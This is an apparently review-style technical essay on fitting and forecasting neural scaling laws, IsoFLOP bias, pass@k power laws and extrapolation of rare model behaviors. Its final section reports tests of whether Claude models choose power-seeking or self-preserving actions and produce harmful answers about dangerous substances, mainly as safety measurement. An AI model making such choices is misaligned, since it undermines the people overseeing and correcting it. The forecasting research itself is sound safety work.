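2. Take a box of parameter values, meaning a range for each parameter. The box's lowest corner now gives its lowest prediction for every run, and its highest corner gives the highest.
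3. Compare these predictions with the measured losses. If a box predicts between 2.30 and 2.40 for a run that measured 2.50, every setting in the box is at least 4% off for that run. Combining the penalties for these unavoidable errors gives a lower bound for the box.
4. Discard the box if its lower bound is worse than the best fit found so far. Otherwise, split it in two and repeat.
5. Stop when the best fit is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest bound that remains.

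A similar search finds the range of forecasts. It starts with the boxes that allow the highest loss at the target scale, discards those that cannot contain a near-optimal fit, and splits the rest until it finds the highest possible forecast. A second search finds the lowest possible forecast.

Certifying each end of the range took less than a minute for a law with three parameters, but certifying a range for the five-parameter law at the necessary precision would have exceeded the available computing budget. The 14- to 146-fold differences therefore come from an ordinary local search, and the true ranges could be wider but not narrower.

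The certificate covers only the optimization and doesn't guarantee the forecast. It treats the measured losses as exact, although training the same models again with different random seeds would give slightly different losses and a different band. The 1% tolerance is also not a confidence level. With only ten noisy points, a 95% confidence interval would include fits that are tens of percent worse than the best. If the formula is wrong, the true value can fall outside the certified band, as it did in the synthetic example.

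### The bias of the parabola method

Many researchers use the IsoFLOP method to divide a budget between model size and data, instead of fitting the full formula. It is one of three methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and all the runs on an IsoFLOP curve use the same number of FLOPs.) At each of several budgets, the researcher trains models of different sizes, fits a parabola to the loss against the logarithm of size, and takes the size at the lowest point as the best. The researcher then fits a straight line to the logarithm of best size against the logarithm of budget, and its slope is the allocation exponent.

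The true curve is not a parabola. With a budget of C = 6ND, the loss is

L = E + A/N^α_N + B·(6N/C)^α_D

As ln N increases, the second term falls exponentially and the third rises exponentially. If α_N and α_D are equal, the two sides of the curve are mirror images, and the parabola's lowest point is in the right place. If α_N is larger, the loss rises more steeply toward small models than toward large ones. A parabola cannot be lopsided, so its lowest point shifts toward larger models. For 15 evenly spaced sizes between e^(−h) and e^h times the best one, the shift is approximately

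ln(estimated size / best size) ≈ 0.114·(α_N − α_D)·h²

The error therefore grows with the square of the sampling range. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, measured it on simulated losses without noise. With Chinchilla's published exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, the recommended number of training tokens was 0.3% too low when the sizes ran from half to twice the best size, and 5.1% too low when they ran from a sixteenth to 16 times. With exponents of about 0.46 and 0.15, the errors over the same two ranges were 1.7% and 23%.

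This bias is the same at every budget, so the allocation exponent is still right, but every recommended size is off by the same factor. A second bias arises when samples are off-center, with most models too large or most too small, which can happen because researchers don't know the best size in advance. If the samples drift further off-center as budgets grow, the exponent is wrong too, and the error increases with extrapolation. Narrow sampling ranges reduce the first bias but make the second worse.

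### What a wrong allocation costs

Moderate errors in model size waste little compute, because the loss is nearly flat around its minimum. If both scaling exponents equal k and the model is too large or too small by a factor f, the wasted share of the budget is

1 − cosh(k·ln f)^(−2/k)

where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine. For small errors this is about k·(ln f)². With k = 0.35, close to the corrected Chinchilla exponents, it gives:

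| Error in model size | Compute wasted |
|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 1% |
| 1.6 times | 7% |
| 2 times | 15% |
| 5 times | 58% |

By this formula, following the original Chinchilla fit would have wasted about 11% of the budget, because it recommended about 40 billion parameters where the corrected fit recommends 72 billion. If the true allocation exponent is 0.5, a developer who used Kaplan and colleagues' value of 0.73 to extrapolate by a factor of 1,000 in compute would train a model about five times too large and waste more than half the budget. An error of 0.02 in the exponent, which is the standard error of the corrected fit, would waste less than 1%.

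Czech and colleagues estimated how much the choice of fitting method could cost for Meta's Llama 3. They recovered the results of its small training runs from a published figure and extrapolated to the budget of the largest Llama 3 model, 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The parabola method put the optimal number of training tokens about 60% higher than a direct fit of the full formula did. If the direct fit is right, using the higher number would waste 6.5% of the budget, or about $1.4 million, with a 90% interval of $0.4 million to $2.9 million.

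The dollar figure is probably too low. It implies that the whole run would cost about $21 million. At the assumed price of $2 per hour for an H100 chip running at half its peak speed, the run would cost about $43 million, taking peak speed to be the chip's standard speed for 16-bit arithmetic. The waste would then be about $2.8 million.

Unequal exponents explain little of the 6.5% waste, because the two exponents for Llama 3 are nearly the same. When Czech and colleagues simulated training runs with those exponents and badly drifting samples, the parabola method wasted only 0.2% of the budget. Most of the 6.5% came from flaws in the real samples. Removing off-center points, and budgets where the loss barely curved, brought the two methods into close agreement. Unequal exponents matter more for some models that combine text with audio or images. In simulations based on two of these models,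 the parabola method wasted 8% and 10% of the budget.

Their remedy is to fit the full formula but search over only the two exponents, α_N and α_D, which makes the optimization easy. For any fixed pair of exponents, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares finds the best values of these three directly. A grid of 1,024 starting points allows 32 values for each of two parameters, but only four for each of five.

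In noisy simulations with very unequal exponents and drifting samples, the worst error in the allocation exponent was 34% with this method, 44% with the standard recipe and 716% with parabolas. Even with equal exponents and perfectly centered samples, the parabola estimates had about eight times the variance of the others.

The shortcut relies on squared errors, so a failed training run can distort the fit. Czech and colleagues usually remove outliers before fitting. The shortcut also doesn't work with the standard Huber loss on logarithms, which extrapolates better in Mlodozeniec and Frei's informal experience. It still returns only one set of parameter values, without showing which others fit almost as well.

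### Stating the uncertainty of a forecast

Researchers have four main ways to express how far off a forecast might be:

| Method | What it accounts for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Random differences between training runs | Assumes the formula is right and needs a reliable optimizer |
| Near-optimal band | All parameter values that fit about equally well | Assumes the formula is right and ignores random differences |
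| Bayesian extrapolation | Random differences and several possible curve shapes | Depends on the shapes considered in advance |
| Held-out large runs | Every source of error, up to the size of those runs | Expensive, so there are few tests |

A bootstrap also captures some of the uncertainty about which parameter values are right, because small changes in the data can change the best fit a lot. This works only if the optimizer finds the best fit for each resample, which it did not in the original Chinchilla analysis.

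The Bayesian approach starts with a prior, a probability for each possible curve before seeing any data, and then updates it with the data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to do this in one step in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*. They generated 1.6 million artificial scaling curves, some falling steadily, some with up to three breaks, and some rising for a while before falling again. The network learned to predict the rest of each curve from its first part, giving a probability for each possible value. It can then do the same for real curves without further fitting.

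On 72 curves from image classification, the network's typical error was 2.8%, compared with 4.1% for the best conventional fit. It also assigned a higher probability to the true values than older Bayesian methods did. The advantage was greatest on curves that temporarily rise. A conventional formula did better on the simple curves from machine translation, perhaps because the network's predictions allowed for complications that those curves lacked.

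In their prior, Lee and colleagues assume that if the loss is falling at the end of the data, the curve has no further breaks, because allowing them would make the forecasts too vague to use. A researcher whose data stopped just before a break, such as the break Großmann and colleagues found in materials science, would therefore get an interval that is too narrow.

### Delphi, a forecast that worked

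In 2026, Will Held and the Marin community, an open research project, used 81 small training runs to forecast the loss of a much larger one. The small runs, part of their Delphi suite, covered seven compute budgets, the largest about 3.6 × 10^20 operations. The larger run used 10^23 operations, about 300 times that budget, to train a model with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They registered the forecast in advance, and it was within 0.2% of the final loss, according to Marin's model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*.

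The result is surprising because Delphi is one of the four datasets in which Mlodozeniec and Frei found at least a 14-fold ambiguity at this distance. But a wide range of near-optimal fits includes both good and bad forecasts.

The training recipe probably helped most. Marin used the same architecture and data mixture at every scale and set the learning rate by a fixed rule that lowers it as the number of tokens grows. This made uneven tuning less likely to bend the curve. *Skaling* (2026), which compares several scaling formulas, gives the same reason for using near-optimal settings in every run: the losses then reflect "the scaling behaviour of the architecture rather than hyperparameter mistuning".

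*Predict before you train* (2026), a particle physics study, had similar success with careful tuning. It covers 136 combinations of budget and model size, using the best result for each from several learning rates and random seeds. The fitted law predicted the results of five larger models to within 0.66%, though these models used up to 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit.

The predictions also depend on the range of sizes the small runs cover. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a tool for exploring a later stage of training on these models, lets users remove the largest of the small runs and watch the predictions get worse.

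These successes apply to larger models trained in the same way, and forecasts for a different kind of model can be less accurate. Marin's next large project is a model with 535 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active for each token. Its official scaling law was fitted to four smaller runs. *Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026) compared that law with 14 checkpoints from early in training and found an average error of 0.058.

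Li and Liu reduced the error to 0.022 by adding the first 3.8% of the large run's own loss curve to the data. Without those early observations, their method's error was 0.079, worse than the official law's. Their 90% interval covered all 14 checkpoints, but this is closer to one successful test than to 14, because neighboring points on a single loss curve usually miss in the same direction. The checkpoints also spanned less than 15% of the planned training. The same approach helped on Delphi's seven held-out runs, where adding the first 20% of each loss curve reduced the average error on the rest by 56%.

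Forecasting benchmark scores takes an extra step because small models score close to chance on many tests. Marin first forecasts a smoother measure, such as the probability the model gives to the right answer, and then converts it to a score using results from other developers' models. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that this approach is limited when the conversion relies on models that already outperform the one being forecast. A developer training the most capable model yet would have no such models.

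## Power laws in success and failure rates over repeated attempts

A power-law curve can come from averaging over tasks of different difficulty, even if no single task follows a power law. When a model tries each task many times, the chance that every try has failed falls exponentially on each task, but the average of this chance over all tasks can fall as a power of the number of tries.

### From a distribution to a curve

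Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each independent try. The chance that k tries all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. If p varies across tasks with density f(p), the average failure rate is

F(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k·f(p) dp

with the integral running from 0 to 1. When k is large, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), so a task contributes little unless its p is around 1/k or smaller. Only the density near zero matters. If that density is C·p^(b−1), substituting z = kp, as *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) does, gives

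F(k) ≈ C·k^(−b)·∫ z^(b−1)·e^(−z) dz = C·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

where the integral now runs from 0 to infinity and Γ(b), the gamma function, is its value. For example, if p is uniform between 0 and 1, then C and b are both 1 and the formula gives 1/k. The exact average is 1/(k + 1), which is almost the same for large k.

The power law ends if there are no very hard tasks. If p is uniform between 0.01 and 1, the average failure rate is 0.99^k/(k + 1):

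| Tries | One task with p = 0.01 | p uniform from 0 to 1 | p uniform from 0.01 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9.1% | 8.2% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.99% | 0.36% |
| 300 | 4.9% | 0.33% | 0.016% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.10% | 0.000004% |

On log-log axes, the slope of the last column steepens from about 1 at 10 tries to 2 at 100 and 4 at 300. Every real benchmark has a hardest task. Among 128 tasks with uniformly distributed p, that task typically has a p near 1/128, so the average failure rate also starts to fall exponentially after a few hundred tries. If the model cannot solve some tasks (p = 0), the curve levels off instead, and *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) notes that no amount of sampling fixes this.

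The density of p can also thin out near zero without a sharp cutoff. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) proves that if the density vanishes fast enough there, the failure rate falls faster than any power of k. A log-normal distribution of p has the same effect, although with a large σ the curve can still look like a power law.

The failure curve is also a survival function, because F(k) is the share of tasks that need more than k tries. The number of tries needed therefore has a power-law tail with exponent α = b + 1. If b is 1 or less, the average number of tries is infinite.

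### Repeated sampling in practice

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how many problems language models solve at least once in up to 10,000 tries. Pythia-160M, a very small model, solved 0.27% of problems from the MATH benchmark on a single try and 57% within 10,000 tries. If the model had had a 0.27% chance of solving each problem on every try, the chance of failing a given problem 10,000 times would have been about two in a trillion, but it failed to solve 43% of them. The problems must therefore have differed greatly in difficulty.

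For most models and benchmarks, the success rate S(k) roughly followed

−ln S(k) = A·k^(−b)

When failures are rare, −ln S(k) nearly equals the failure rate, so the formula is approximately the power law derived above. It fitted less well on some problems that required formal proofs, and it did not apply to the Pythia models on competitive programming, where they solved no problems.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained these curves by how p, the probability of success on a single attempt, is distributed across problems. They proved that a density proportional to p^(b−1) near zero produces the power law and that, under mild conditions, a power law in k requires such a density. They tested the explanation on seven Pythia models and 128 MATH problems. On each problem, −ln S(k) fell exponentially, as expected, while the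 average across problems followed a power law. Attack success rates showed the same pattern, except for one model, which had no prompts with very low success probabilities and did not follow a power law.

The fitted exponent b rose from 0.194 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.370 for the largest. Halving the failure rate takes 2^(1/b) times as many tries, which is about 36 times as many at 0.194 and 6.5 times at 0.370. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) derives a similar trend in a simple mathematical model, where part of the distribution near p = 0 thins out as training reduces the model's error, while another part reflects difficulty that training cannot remove.

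The smallest exponents are not reliable estimates of b near p = 0. The theorem applies when k is so large that failures are rare, but the fitted curve for the smallest model still implies a 74% failure rate after 10,000 tries. Even 10,000 tries cannot reliably distinguish a problem with p = 0.00001 from an impossible one, so they reveal little about the part of the distribution that determines the eventual exponent.

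Schaeffer and colleagues suggest two reasons why benchmarks might have the distribution of difficulty needed to produce a power law. Designers choose problems with a wide spread of difficulty, and researchers are more likely to pay attention to results that show a power law. In either case, the exponent depends on both the model and the set of problems, so choosing different problems could change it.

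### Predicting success after many tries

Developers want to predict success after thousands of tries from a few dozen. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) explain why fitting a line to the measured success rates works badly. The rates at different numbers of tries (k) are calculated from the same tries, so their errors are correlated, and some rates are much noisier than others. The range of k may also be too narrow to show the slowest-falling part of the curve.

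Suppose that p, the chance of solving a task on a single try, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for 95% of tasks. For the other 5%, p is concentrated near zero, and the share still unsolved after k tries is (k + 1)^(−0.2). A straight line on log-log axes through the overall failure rates at 1 and 10 tries predicts that 0.14% of tasks will remain unsolved after 10,000 tries. The true figure is 0.80%, almost all of it from the hard 5%.

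Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a Beta distribution to p, whose density is proportional to p^(b−1)·(1 − p)^(c−1). They choose b and c by maximum likelihood from the number of successes on each problem, and the predicted failure rate is

F(k) = Γ(b + c)·Γ(c + k) / (Γ(c)·Γ(b + c + k))

They also give more tries to problems with few successes, because those problems determine the result at large k. They tested the method on sets of 100 to 200 problems, with 10,000 recorded tries per problem. Using a total budget of 10,000 tries, an average of 50 to 100 per problem, the method predicted the measured success rates more closely than the older methods did.

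Part of this advantage may come from comparison with a weak baseline. As printed, their straight-line method makes the logarithm of the success rate linear in ln k, and some of its predictions exceeded 100%. Brown and colleagues' formula cannot exceed 100%, so it might have done better. A Beta distribution always produces a power law for large k, so fitting one assumes the power law rather than testing it.

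*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that this kind of assumption is usually unavoidable. With n tries per task, the counts of successes determine the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n, but not the averages of higher powers. The failure rate after k tries depends on averages up to p^k, so if k is larger than n, testing more tasks does not generally determine that rate.

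For example, suppose that p is uniform in one set of tasks, while in another set half the tasks have p = 0.211 and half have p = 0.789. With three tries per task, both sets give the same distribution of successes, however many tasks there are. But after 30 tries, the failure rate is 3.2% in the first set, where it falls as a power law, and 0.04% in the second, where it falls exponentially.

Singh and Singh measured this ambiguity using the 10,000 tries per problem that Brown and colleagues had published. They calculated how precisely the failure rate after 1,000 tries could be estimated from 16 tries per problem, assuming unlimited problems of the same kind. The highest and lowest rates compatible with the counts differed by a factor of 1.5 to more than 2,600, depending on the model and benchmark. With 64 tries per problem, the range on MATH shrank to about 3%. Sampling noise in a benchmark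 of ordinary size would widen these ranges.

The Beta distribution did badly on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. On one problem, the model succeeded in only 13 of 10,000 tries, but its success rate was above 20% on all the others. After 1,000 tries, the average failure rate across problems was about 0.2%, nearly all of it from that one problem. The Beta forecast of this rate was at least 85 times too low because a smooth distribution fitted to all the problems did not capture the outlier.

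### Forecasting rare model behavior

Developers face a similar problem with harmful outputs, which may not appear in a test of 1,000 queries but can appear once a model has answered millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability p that each query produces a given behavior, even if it did not do so in a single try. They then forecast the highest p in a much larger set of queries:

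1. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and plot the logarithm of the share of queries at or above each score against the score.
3. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = d − cψ.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the highest score among n queries.

Solving the last step for p shows that −ln p falls as n^(−1/c), a power law in the number of queries. Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have a p of at least 0.1% and the top 0.1% have a p of at least 1%. Each tenfold increase in queries then multiplies −ln p by two thirds, so the forecast p for the worst query is 4.6% among 10,000 queries and 13% among 100,000. Assuming instead that p itself grows as a power of n would give a forecast of 100% for 100,000 queries.

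Jones and colleagues tested the method on several versions of Claude from 2024, using model-written queries about dangerous substances. In most of the tests, p was the probability of one specific harmful answer or of a key word in it, because this is much cheaper to compute than the probability of any harmful answer. They also tested whether instructions given to the model before a conversation made it choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. Most forecasts used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict results for 10,000 to 90,000. The rival method fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which makes −ln p log-normal. These are the average errors in orders of magnitude, where 1 means a factor of ten:

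| Quantity | Line through top ten scores | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a specific harmful answer | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, with one reply per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |

In the first row, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. For the average error to be 1.7 orders of magnitude, the rest must have missed by more than three on average. The line underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, while the log-normal did so in 72%, so the line's errors were less likely to give false reassurance.

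In a smaller test that came closer to what developers want to know, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 replies per query and counted those containing the key word anywhere. The average error for the worst query was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the worst query in the test would remain the worst gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude, or a factor of three. The larger set had at most 10,000 queries.

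### The tail assumption

The forecasts depend on the scores having an exponential tail with the same slope in the test and in deployment. Jones and colleagues justify this with a theorem that the maximum of many observations usually approaches one of three distributions, and they choose the Gumbel. But the theorem does not guarantee that the logarithm of the survival function follows a straight line over several orders of magnitude. For normally distributed scores, it keeps bending downward, even though their maximum also approaches a Gumbel distribution. The log-normal alternative is therefore compatible with the same theorem. This alternative also uses all the scores instead of the highest ten, so the comparison does not show how much of its larger error comes from the shape of its tail.

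Ten observations give only a rough estimate of the slope. Even an efficient estimate of 1/c from ten independent scores has a standard error of about 32%. In the example above, shifting the estimate by one standard error in either direction changes the forecast for 100,000 queries from 13% to 7% or 21%.

Estimating the shape of the tail from the data takes many more observations than assuming it. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, fitted generalized Pareto distributions to the toxicity scores of model outputs. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, which left 100 scores above the threshold, adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to raise the shape parameter ξ by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The pilot had passed its goodness-of-fit tests, but the difference of 0.28 was only about one standard error. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference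 of 0.10 takes at least 1,570 scores above the threshold for each model.

The estimates of ξ also depended on the scale of the scores. On the original scale from 0 to 1, four models had estimates between 0.9 and 1.2, which suggests very heavy tails. After Zhou converted each score s to ln(s/(1 − s)), the estimates were between −0.18 and 0. These later estimates support light tails on a logarithmic scale, as Jones and colleagues assume for different scores. However, Zhou also used a higher threshold for them, so the conversion may not explain the whole change.

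Other forecasting tests extrapolate less far. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to predict the highest risk in the other 70%. The set contains 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries and was split at random, so most queries in the 70% have paraphrases in the 30%. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains agents so that a small test forecasts their worst failures more accurately.

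Jones and colleagues suggest their method could extend to billions of queries, which they describe as only slightly more extrapolation on a log-log plot. Extrapolating that far from a test of 1,000 queries would cover at least six orders of magnitude, twice the longest distance they tested. The forecasts also assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. If users change what they ask, or attackers adapt to the model, the highest probabilities can rise even if the fitted line was right for the original queries.
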